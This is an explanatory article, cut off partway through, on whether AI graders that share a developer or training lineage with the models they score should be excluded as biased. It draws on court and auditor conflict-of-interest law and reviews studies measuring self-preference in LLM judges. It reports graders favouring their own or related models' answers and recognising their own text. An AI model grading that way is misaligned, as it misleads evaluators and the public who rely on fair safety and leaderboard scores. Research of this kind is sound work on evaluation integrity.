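# Whether AI graders sharing a developer or training lineage should be presumed biased

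## AI graders, their ties to the models they grade, and the two rules at issue

An AI grader is a language model that scores or ranks the output of other AI models. Companies, academics and government testers use AI graders because much of what a chatbot produces, such as essays and advice, has no single right answer for a simple program to check, and human graders are slow and expensive. The grader often comes from the same company as the model it grades, or one of the two descends from the other through training. Some researchers would bar any grader with such a tie, while others would keep it unless a test shows that it favours related models.

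*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Another term is "autograder". A grader does not have to be specially built. Evaluation software puts the question, the answer and the marking instructions into a template, sends it to the grader and extracts a verdict from the reply. The same general-purpose model can therefore take a test and mark it.

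Grading takes three common forms. In one, pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. For example, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a conversation about the effects of the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, with answers from two models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer because LLaMA's was repetitive and gave no clear examples. A leaderboard can combine many such choices into one rating per model, much as chess federations rate players from their games.

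A grader using a rubric, a list of defined criteria, scores an answer without comparing it with another. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rules for Artificial Analysis' widely read leaderboard, describes this method for a test about long professional documents. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. An answer counts towards the headline score only if it meets every criterion. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that awarding points against fixed criteria differs from choosing freely between two texts, and that the difference is relevant to graders' known biases, including favouritism towards their own text.

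In pass/fail labelling, the grader chooses between only two labels. *Model Grading*, a guide to the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The grader marks a reply correct if it pushes back on the user's false belief and incorrect if it reinforces that belief.

Leaderboards are the most visible use of these grades, and a biased grade misleads their readers. GPT-5.6 Luna is the only grader on several tests that Artificial Analysis runs, and OpenAI's other models take those tests too. Safety tests also depend on graders. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act with awareness of risk, a panel of three models labels each agent's run as safe or not. Developers also use grades in training. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the uses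 of pairwise grading, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists preference-based alignment. In this kind of training, the grader picks the better of two answers and the developer trains a model towards the winners, so a bias in the grades ends up in the next model.

### How a grader and a graded model can be related

From the closest tie to the loosest, the relations are these:

- The grader is the graded model. In the British institute's software this is the fallback. If the evaluator names no grader, the model under test marks its own answers, unless the evaluator has switched on an option that raises an error instead.
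- One model descends from the other, which gives them a common training lineage. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, made Vicuna-13B out of LLaMA-13B. Distillation trains one model on the output of another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the graders that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, examined, has both in its history: the company DeepSeek took a Qwen model made by Alibaba and trained it on output from DeepSeek's own R1.
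- Both belong to one model family, meaning models that a developer releases under one name and that share an architecture or training data. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four such families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5.
- Both come from one developer but from different families. Google, for example, makes Gemma, which anyone can download, and also Gemini, which it sells as a service.
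- The developer of one has money in the developer of the other. Google has invested in Anthropic, so a Gemini grader that scores Anthropic's Claude has a tie of this kind.

This order is approximate. A model distilled from a competitor's model may well write more like that competitor's models than two model families from the same company write like each other, and a rule based on company name would miss that similarity. A grader with none of the listed ties may still not be independent of the model it grades. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that graders trained on overlapping text share preferences regardless of who built them, and that they become less independent as the field's models become more alike.

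### From tie to bias

A grader can be tied to a model without being biased towards it, and Chen and colleagues define bias in a way that preserves this distinction. They write the score a grader gives to an answer r as S(r) ≈ Q(r) + b(r), where Q(r) is the answer's true quality and b(r) is the grader's bias towards it. When the grader compares its own answer with a rival's, the probability that it prefers its own is σ(δ + b), where δ is the gap in quality between the two answers, b is the grader's bias towards its own, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A grader can therefore prefer its own answers because they are much better (a large δ) or because it is strongly biased towards them (a large b), and its win rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

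Looking only at whose answers a grader prefers more often can mislead, as two invented cases show. Suppose careful human readers would prefer a model's answers 60 percent of the time, and the model, acting as grader, also prefers them 60 percent of the time. It favours its own answers more often than not, but there is no sign of bias. Now suppose the readers would prefer its answers 30 percent of the time and the model prefers them 45 percent of the time. It prefers the other answers more often, but still favours its own by 15 percentage points more than the readers would. This problem, called the quality confound, recurs in nearly every attempt to measure favouritism.

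In 2023, when AI grading was new, Zheng and colleagues compared AI graders' preferences with people's to see whether graders favour answers they wrote themselves. They called this possible tendency "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. They concluded that they had too little data, and the differences were too small, to tell. They also explained that a controlled study would be hard because isolating the effect of authorship requires rephrasing an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

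A grader's tie to a model might bias its scores through familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each next word of a text, and it assigns high probabilities (in the field's term, low perplexity) to text like its own. The grader may score such text higher just because it is familiar. *Autonomous Research Agents* attributes self-preference to this, together with the grader's ability to recognise its own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work that links the preference to how familiar the text is, and not only to which model family wrote it. If that is right, the company tie is only a proxy for familiarity, and the bias would favour answers in a familiar style whether or not a related model wrote them.

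A developer could also train a grader, on purpose or by accident, to favour the developer and its products. This would affect a grade only if the grader had some clue to who wrote the answer, so hiding the names, as Artificial Analysis does in its document test, should weaken the bias. Even with names hidden, a subtler bias can remain if a company rewards the same length, tone and manner of refusing in all its models, because a grader from that company may treat that style as the standard of quality. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) draws the practical consequence that agreement between a grader and the model it grades does not automatically count as independent verification.

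The last route runs through the developer and doesn't require a biased grader. A company that runs its own evaluation picks the grader, writes the prompt and sets the pass mark, so it can try several combinations and publish the one that suits it. Even small choices may be enough to change the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats rubric grading as a disguised multiple-choice question, in which the order of the score options in the prompt can affect the verdict. Using an outside grader doesn't prevent this selection, because the developer can try several outside graders too. Disclosure helps more. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators who revise their procedure record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

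### Exclusion and testing

Per se exclusion, a term from law, means removing a grader because of its tie to the graded model, without any evidence about its scores. Several research teams already do this. In the multilingual test reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the organisers chose a third, distinct model as grader to avoid bias within a family. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in political conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main grader and tested no other Anthropic model. Opinions differ on how broad the rule should be. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab advise only against using the same model to write and to judge. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends a grader from a different family whenever vendors are compared, and acknowledges that its own chatbot test breaks this rule.

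One argument for exclusion is that it is easy to apply, since it requires only a list of who made which model, with no experiments or human graders. It is also hard to game, because there is no test for a developer to adjust until its grader passes. Finally, it protects trust. Readers of a safety report can rarely check individual grades, so a rule they can verify from the models' names is useful to them even if the excluded grader would have been fair.

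*Autonomous Research Agents* also argues that statistical calibration, which attaches error margins to a grader's scores, cannot restore independence, because calibrating a self-preferring grader only produces "a tighter interval around the wrong quantity". This argument is persuasive for corrections that rely only on information from the grader, but weaker against a comparison with human verdicts, which add outside information.

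An actual-bias test is an experiment that measures whether a grader favours a model beyond what the quality of its output warrants. For each model that shared a vendor with a grader on the panel, the *AURA-Eval* team drew 250 samples, replaced that grader with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and compared the share of runs labelled safe before and after. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank that a model's own grader gives an answer to a medical question with the average rank from outside graders. Chen and colleagues use the combined verdict of three strong models as their reference and check it against human readers. NAAIMES asks that graders be validated against human judgments on a representative sample and checked for bias.

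Every reference point has weaknesses. An outside grader may be harsher on all models, which is usually called severity, and swapping it in will then look like removing favouritism. To rule this out, the tester has to make the same swap for models with no tie to the original grader and see whether their scores also fall.

Those who prefer testing argue that it keeps good graders in use and treats a grader as biased only when there is evidence. Keeping good graders matters because the companies that make the strongest ones also make the models people most want graded. For its test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three graders, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards any one model or family, though a single grader sampled from the panel decides each comparison. Strict exclusion would force it to use a different set of graders for each company's models.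 NAAIMES, however, calls for the same graders for all outputs, so that differences in score reflect the answers rather than the grading. *Poli-Bias* leaves models related to the grader out of the test, but a leaderboard intended to rank all models cannot do this.

The two rules can be combined. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how AI search tools pick up content, advises evaluators to use different model families for writing and grading, and also to validate the grades on a human sample. A rebuttable presumption, a different compromise, excludes a tied grader unless evidence shows it is fair enough, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use it.

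Any of these arrangements can exclude a fair grader or keep a biased one. Exclusion is more prone to the first error, and the replacement may be a worse grader. It can also keep a biased grader, when one with no declared tie favours the graded model because its style is familiar. Testing mostly risks keeping a biased grader, because a small experiment can miss a real bias. A pass rate near one half, measured on 250 samples, has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, although grading the same samples twice, as *AURA-Eval* does, narrows the margin on the difference between the two pass rates. Careless testers can also reject a fair grader if they mistake a model's real superiority for favouritism.

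Whether it is worse to keep a biased grader or reject a good one depends on what the grade is for. A slightly biased grader may misplace a few models on a leaderboard. In a safety test, it may pass a model that should have failed, so a developer has more reason to risk rejecting a good grader than to trust a doubtful one.

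## How courts and audit law decide when bias is presumed

Courts in England and the United States automatically disqualify a judge for some ties, especially financial ones. For most other ties, they ask how likely the tie is to bias a judge in that position. They rarely try to find out whether the judge was actually biased. American audit law combines the two approaches in a similar way. Judges and legislators made these rules for people, who own shares and feel gratitude, so the reasons behind the rules apply to AI graders better than the rules do.

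### Financial interests

The leading English case began as a dispute over land along a canal. William Dimes, who had bought the local manor, claimed the land and obstructed the canal. The canal company sued him and won before a Vice-Chancellor, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld the ruling on appeal. Dimes did not know that Cottenham owned shares in the company worth several thousand pounds.

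In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside Lord Chancellor Cottenham's decree without asking whether a reasonable person would have suspected him of bias. Lord Campbell, one of the judges, thought it inconceivable that Cottenham's shares had influenced him, but still wanted the decree set aside so that lower tribunals would learn to avoid even the appearance of influence. The disqualification did not extend to the Vice-Chancellor. According to the House of Lords report of the case, he ranked below the Lord Chancellor but did not depend on him, so his own ruling survived and Dimes had to appeal against it separately.

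In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge's financial interest in convicting can violate the Constitution. The mayor of an Ohio village tried people without a jury for breaking the state's alcohol ban, and received $12 in costs per case only if he convicted. The Court accepted that many mayors would not let $12 sway them, but ruled against the arrangement because it would tempt the average person. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the Court noted that such payments had added about $100 a month to the salary of Tumey's mayor. The mayor who convicted Dugan earned the same salary whatever he decided, and the Court found his interest in the fines too remote to presume bias. Even when the interest is financial, then, the constitutional rule involves some judgment about how close it is.

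Congress set a clearer rule for federal judges. Under section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a judge must step aside if he knows that he, his spouse or a minor child living with him has a financial interest in a party, defined as ownership "however small". A judge who knows he owns one share in a bank therefore cannot hear the bank's case, even if no ruling could affect the share price, and the parties cannot waive the rule. The 1948 version required a "substantial interest", which left room to argue over amounts, and Congress rewrote it in 1974.

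Some exceptions keep the rule workable. Owning a mutual fund does not count as an interest in the companies whose shares it holds, unless the judge helps to manage the fund. Government bonds count only if the outcome could substantially affect their value. A judge who discovers an interest after putting substantial time into a case can usually sell it and stay on. The section also covers non-financial conflicts. A judge must step aside if he once acted as a lawyer in the same matter, or if a close relative is a party or a lawyer in the case.

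A strict rule like section 455 does little harm when another judge can take the case, and it avoids disputes over how much money it takes to sway someone. An AI grader owns no shares, so a similar rule for graders would have to be based on the developer's finances. A developer that sells the graded model clearly has an interest in the score. Whether that interest affects the grader's verdicts depends on how the developer trained the grader and set up the test.

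### From money to shared causes

The House of Lords extended automatic disqualification beyond financial interests in a case about Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. In November 1998 the Law Lords ruled three to two that he had no immunity from arrest and extradition. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, had joined the case to argue against immunity. Lord Hoffmann, who voted with the majority, was an unpaid director and chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and Pinochet's lawyers learned of the directorship only after the ruling.

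Pinochet's lawyers did not claim that Lord Hoffmann was actually biased, but the Lords set the decision aside and gave their reasons in January 1999 in *Pinochet (No 2)*. Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that a party's interest in a case can be a cause rather than money, and that a judge who helps the party promote that cause is in effect judging his own case.

Of these cases, *Pinochet (No 2)* is the closest to that of an AI grader from the same company as the graded model. Hoffmann's charity and Amnesty were legally separate but under common control, much as Gemma and Gemini are separate model families from the same developer. But Hoffmann had chosen to promote Amnesty's aims. A grader has a comparable commitment to its developer's success only if training gave it one, which needs to be tested by experiment.

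Almost everyone supports some cause, so the extension could have disqualified a great many judges. In *Locabail v Bayfield Properties* (decided 1999, reported 2000), the Court of Appeal advised against extending automatic disqualification any further unless an important principle required it. It also exempted financial interests too small to affect a judge's decision. The court could not imagine a sound objection based on a judge's religion, ethnic origin, sex or age, and it thought a judge's education, past employment or club memberships would not ordinarily support one either.

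Only one of the five challenges before the court succeeded. In that case, a part-time judge hearing an injury claim had published articles strongly critical of insurers, and the court thought there was a real danger that these views had affected his ruling. A judge's education, perhaps the nearest human counterpart to shared training data, was not normally enough to remove him.

### Asking how likely bias is

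For ties outside the automatic rule, English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The House of Lords settled on that wording in *Porter v Magill* (2001), in which an auditor, John Magill, was accused of bias. He had announced provisional findings to the press before finishing his investigation of Westminster City Council's policy of selling homes in marginal wards to people likely to vote Conservative. The Lords thought the publicity was a mistake but held that such an observer would not infer that Magill had closed his mind.

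In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), three protesters who had spilled blood at an American army base objected to their trial judge because, they said, he had been hostile to one of them at an earlier trial. The Supreme Court held that opinions a judge forms from the evidence are not grounds for removal unless they show favouritism or antagonism so deep that the judge cannot be fair. Justice Scalia wrote in the main opinion that a judge's low view of a defendant may be deserved, in which case it is not bias. Chen and colleagues separate quality from bias in an AI grader's scores for the same reason.

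Justice Kennedy agreed with the result in *Liteky* but preferred a test based on how the judge's attitude would appear to others. He later wrote the majority opinion in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the best-known American case on likely bias. A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against Massey for fraud and related wrongs. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, backed Brent Benjamin, a challenger in the election for the state's highest court.

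Blankenship gave Benjamin's campaign the legal maximum of $1,000. He also gave almost $2.5 million to a political group that opposed the sitting judge, and spent just over $500,000 on letters and advertisements. The total, about $3 million, was more than all Benjamin's other supporters spent and three times what his own committee spent. Benjamin won with 53.3 percent of the vote. He refused three times to withdraw from Massey's appeal and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the $50 million verdict.

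The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution required Benjamin to withdraw. Kennedy considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to the rest of the campaign, its apparent effect on the result, and its timing, because it was foreseeable that the new judge would hear Massey's appeal. Caperton did not have to prove that the money had won the election. Kennedy compared Blankenship to a man who chooses the judge in his own case. A developer that selects the grader for its own evaluation is in a similar position, even if another company built the grader.

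### Why courts avoid the question of actual bias

Benjamin had examined his own motives and explained in four opinions why he saw no reason to withdraw. Kennedy did not dispute his sincerity, but replied that judges can misread their own motives and that an appeal court cannot easily check a judge's self-examination. Checking was even harder in this case because Benjamin alone decided the facts about his own bias.

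The Supreme Court had already taken this approach in *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986). A judge on Alabama's highest court had cast the deciding vote for punitive damages against an insurer while he was the lead plaintiff in a nearly identical lawsuit. The Court declined to decide whether his own lawsuit had influenced him, and held that the temptation was enough to disqualify him. His colleagues might also have gained a little as possible members of a class action against their insurers, but the Court thought that interest too remote to matter. *Caperton* quotes an admission from *In re Murchison* (1955) that rules like this sometimes remove judges who have no bias.

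Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters in *Caperton*, objected that "probability of bias" has no clear limit. He said the Constitution had until then required disqualification in only two situations: when a judge had a financial interest, and in certain trials for contempt of court. He listed forty questions that the new standard left open, including how much money is too much, whether the probability of bias fades with time after the election, whether a company's spending counts as that of its executives, and whether close friendship with a lawyer is now a ground for disqualifying a judge.

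Roberts predicted that losing parties would keep accusing judges of bias, each claiming theirs was the most extreme case yet, and that this would damage public trust in the courts. He cited a 1989 ruling on double punishment that the Court had meant for rare cases and abandoned eight years later as unworkable. Kennedy answered that Caperton's facts were exceptional and that the Court's earlier rulings on temptation had not led to a flood of motions.

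A likelihood test for AI graders would raise questions like those Roberts listed. Evaluators would have to decide how much training data two models may share, or how many versions must pass before a distilled model counts as independent of its source. A flat ban based on company names avoids these questions. A numerical limit on measured favouritism, such as two percentage points, also avoids them, though courts cannot measure a judge's favouritism this way.

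### When every judge has a conflict

Automatic disqualification works only if someone else can decide the case. Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may sit when every available judge has the same conflict. The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019) traces the rule to England in 1430 and its American history to *Evans v. Gore* (1920). In that case, a federal judge challenged the income tax on his own salary, and the Supreme Court heard the challenge even though its members paid the same tax.

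In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges contested laws that had cancelled their pay rises. Every federal judge, including the justices of the Supreme Court, had an interest in the result. The Court held that section 455 did not disqualify them all, because the judges who sued would then have had no court to hear their case. No justice dissented, though Justice Blackmun took no part. In a later dispute over judges' pay, the Department of Justice relied on *Will* in its *Reply Brief for the United States* to argue that a justice may sit despite section 455 when withdrawal would deny the parties a fair forum.

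*Dimes* contains a smaller example of the same tolerance. No one could appeal to the House of Lords against the Vice-Chancellor's ruling until the Lord Chancellor formally entered it in the record. Cottenham had done so despite his shares, and the Lords accepted the entry as valid so that the appeal could go ahead.

Under the rule of necessity, courts let a judge with a conflict of interest hear a case when no judge without one is available. The judge is no less likely to be biased, but courts accept that risk because otherwise no one could decide the case. Evaluators would face the same choice if every capable AI grader had a tie to the graded model.

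### Auditors

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addresses this conflict in Rule 2-01 of its Regulation S-X. Under the rule's general standard, which is much like the one in *Porter v Magill*, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that the auditor could judge impartially. The rule also lists ties that automatically disqualify an auditor from being considered independent. An accounting firm may not own any stock in a company it audits, and neither may the people who work on the audit, their spouses or their dependants. As with federal judges, a small stake in a diversified fund that invests in the company does not normally count.

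After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress added more outright bans in section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A firm that audits a listed company may not keep that company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. The section also bans actuarial, management, investment banking and legal services. Many of these jobs would leave the firm checking its own work. The firm may provide tax advice if the company's audit committee approves in advance.

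The SEC's version of these bans is less absolute than the statute's wording. A firm may still provide some services, including bookkeeping and valuation, if it is reasonable to conclude that its auditors will not have to examine the results, so the ban on those services works as a rebuttable presumption.

Neither rule removes the most obvious tie, the auditor's fee. Outside assessors of AI systems often depend on developers in the same way, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can create conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that auditors come to see the accounts as the client does through a series of small accommodations, which it calls "moral seduction", and that they seldom knowingly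 sell a false opinion. Accounting leaves room for this because many of its questions, such as how much a doubtful debt is worth, have no single right answer.

*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of this argument. Participants valued a fictional company that was up for sale, some as the buyer's auditor and some as the seller's. Their valuations leaned towards the side they served, even when the researchers asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, so the participants apparently believed their own biased figures. If so, an auditor's sincere assurance of impartiality is weak evidence of it, and Kennedy's distrust of introspection has some experimental support.

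A laboratory exercise cannot show how often real audits go wrong, or which ties are to blame. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, tested whether the fees companies paid their auditors for other services were linked to later corrections of the companies' published accounts. They found no significant link for systems design or internal audit work, both of which Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had fewer corrections. Published corrections include only the errors that someone found, so the study does not prove that the banned services were harmless, but it suggests that Congress may have banned some harmless arrangements along with the harmful ones.

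### Testing the decision-maker again

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman could detect bias because they gave people in different roles the same company to value. Their comparison shows an average difference between groups, but not whether a particular auditor misjudged a particular client. A court has even less evidence. To measure Benjamin's bias, it would have needed him to decide Massey's appeal many times, sometimes with another company's name on the papers, and each time without remembering the earlier hearings.

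An evaluator can test an AI grader for bias by collecting a thousand answers from related and unrelated models, removing the models' names and having the grader score them all. The evaluator can then attach false names to the same answers and run the test again to see how much the names affect the scores. Grading each answer in a fresh session prevents earlier verdicts from influencing later ones. To find out whether the grader favours related models even when names are hidden, the evaluator can compare its scores with those of human readers.

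Kennedy's reasons for not investigating actual bias are much weaker when the decision-maker is a model, because someone other than the grader can test it and decide whether it is biased, without relying on its account of its own motives. But a test covers only the model version, instructions and kind of task that the evaluator used, and a developer can replace the model behind a product name without changing the name.

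A developer that reruns a grader in private also does little to address Lord Campbell's concern, which was outsiders' confidence. A company that reports finding no bias in its own grader asks for the same trust that Benjamin did. Outsiders can check the claim only if they have the answers, the instructions and access to the same version of the grader.

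## A model that grades its own answers

Self-grading is the closest tie a grader can have to the model it grades, so it is the strongest candidate for per se exclusion. Researchers have also tested it more than any other tie, and they disagree about how much of the apparent favouritism is real.

### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections that already contained human-written summaries. They then showed each model two unlabelled summaries of the same article, one its own and one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better, to measure self-preference, and which one it had written, to measure self-recognition.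 They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the order alone often decided the answer. Llama 2 reversed its preference after the swap in 89 percent of pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 25 percent.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all showed their strongest self-preference when their summaries were compared with human ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90 percent, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with accuracy across the fine-tuned versions.

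Any extra training might have changed both the model's ability to recognize its own text and its preference for that text. To check, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned other versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These versions showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference, even without training in recognition. This strengthens the evidence that the two are linked, but the researchers acknowledged that they had not proved that recognition causes preference.

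They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so they could not rule out that a model preferred its own because those summaries were better. But they did have indirect evidence of bias. When two models graded the same pairs, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries added up to more than 100 percent, so at least one model must have overrated its own work.

However, a grader can overrate its own work without favouring it. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's in 80 percent of pairs. If GPT-4 judges accurately, it prefers its own summaries 80 percent of the time. If Llama 2 cannot tell the difference and guesses, it prefers its own 50 percent of the time. The rates add up to 130 percent even though neither model has favoured itself.

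### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality. They gave 20 models the same 100 requests and had two outside graders, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar when asked for an easy way to clean it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

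Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, made by the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1 percent of pairs. To find out how often it would firmly choose any given answer, the researchers also showed it equal pairs written by other models, with one answer designated in advance as the target. It chose the target both times in 43.4 percent of pairs. (This baseline is below one half because a verdict that changes with the order counts for neither answer.) The self-preference score is the difference:

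β = ρ − ρ₀ = 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307

Here ρ is the rate at which the model firmly chooses its own answers and ρ₀ is the baseline. A model that guesses, or always picks the first answer, scores near zero.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no reliable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against itself, with a score of −0.229.

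Stronger models were not reliably fairer. Neither the quality of a model's own answers nor its accuracy in easy cases, where the outside graders' scores were at least 2.5 points apart, predicted its bias. Of the thirteen models that chose the better answer in at least 80 percent of easy cases, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, the researchers' cutoff for a substantial bias, and four were biased against themselves by more than that. Bias also varied between versions from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of 0.024, compared with 0.226 for the later DeepSeek-V3.2, so a developer cannot assume that a new version will be fair because the previous one was.

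On these figures, a ban on self-grading would have removed ten capable graders with a substantial bias and only three without one. But four of the ten graded their own answers too harshly, the opposite of the error such a ban is meant to prevent.

The exact scores warrant caution. The two outside graders differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap that counted as equal. Human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with about 80 percent of the equal-or-unequal decisions, although the researchers had picked difficult cases. The baseline also doesn't correct for a general preference for a certain style. A model that writes long answers and prefers long answers from any source will choose its own more often than the baseline and appear to favour itself.

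Google makes both Gemini, one of the outside graders, and the two Gemma models in the test. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, the researchers would have matched them with better answers, making Gemma's self-preference look smaller than it was. Both Gemma models still had self-preference scores above 0.15.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the models that favoured their own answers. Instead of asking a single overall question, they had the grader choose between the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving its verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average, and the graders remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9 percent, so the other three improved much less. Even LongCat's remaining bias, about 0.09, was above the researchers' cutoff.

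### When the grader cannot solve the question

A model that gets a maths problem wrong may also be bad at marking it. If it has to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one, and cannot tell which is which, it will pick its own about half the time. A study that counts votes for the grader's own wrong answers will record those guesses as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that much of the earlier evidence was of this kind, and designed a control to find out:

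1. Pick questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than the answer of another model, called the reference. For maths, code and multiple-choice questions an answer key or a program decides this. For open-ended tasks, outside AI graders decide.
2. Show the grader both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference answer. Put that answer in place of the grader's own and ask again.
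4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The result for each question is:

Δs = s(own answer, reference) − s(substitute, reference)

where s is the probability that the grader votes for the first answer in the brackets. Suppose a grader votes for its own wrong answers 50 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45 percent of the time. The older method would record 50 percent. The control attributes 45 points of that to difficulty in telling good answers from bad, and leaves 5 points that might be self-preference.

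Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control removed 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the older method had measured. That figure is a share of the measured bias, not the share of graders that are fair or the improvement in their accuracy.

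The results also varied widely between graders. In about half of the experiments, the grader still showed statistically significant self-preference. In others, the bias fell by more than 100 percent because the grader voted for other models' worse answers more often than for its own. These cases raise the average. The table gives examples of both.

| Grader | Task | Questions | Votes for its own worse answer | Left after the control |
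|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 324 | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Translation | 543 | 31.0% | +3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

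The last row comes from the rerun of the Panickssery experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had negative results on both news collections, which removes much of the evidence that their preference for their own summaries was unfair. However, GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were worse. The rerun also did not settle whether a model's ability to recognise its own work is linked to its preference for that work, because a model can recognise its work and prefer it only when it is good.

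The control guarantees that the substitute answer was also worse than the reference, but not that it was equally bad. A nearly correct answer will attract more votes than an absurd one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the grader's, and then using only substitutes from models of similar ability. The overall pattern held. A grader that favours its whole model family would also vote for substitutes from that family, which would hide its self-preference, but removing those substitutes changed the results little.

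Guessing is less likely to explain the positive scores that Yang and colleagues found. A grader that guesses will rarely differ much from the study's baseline, because it also guesses on other models' answers. The two studies used different methods and mostly different models, and both found self-preference in some graders but not in others, which makes it harder to justify a rule that treats all self-graders alike.

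A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will pass many of its own wrong answers, even if it favours no one. Replacing it with an unrelated grader that is just as weak would not help, because that grader would pass many of the same answers. The evaluator needs a more capable grader, and a rule based on a shared developer or training lineage doesn't select for one.

### Labels and blinding

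The simplest remedy short of exclusion is blinding, or hiding each answer's author from the grader. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the author's identity matters in an experiment that removed writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each made 30 such selections but never wrote the story. All ten then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

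Because every sentence came from the list, phrasing could not reveal which model had made a selection. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

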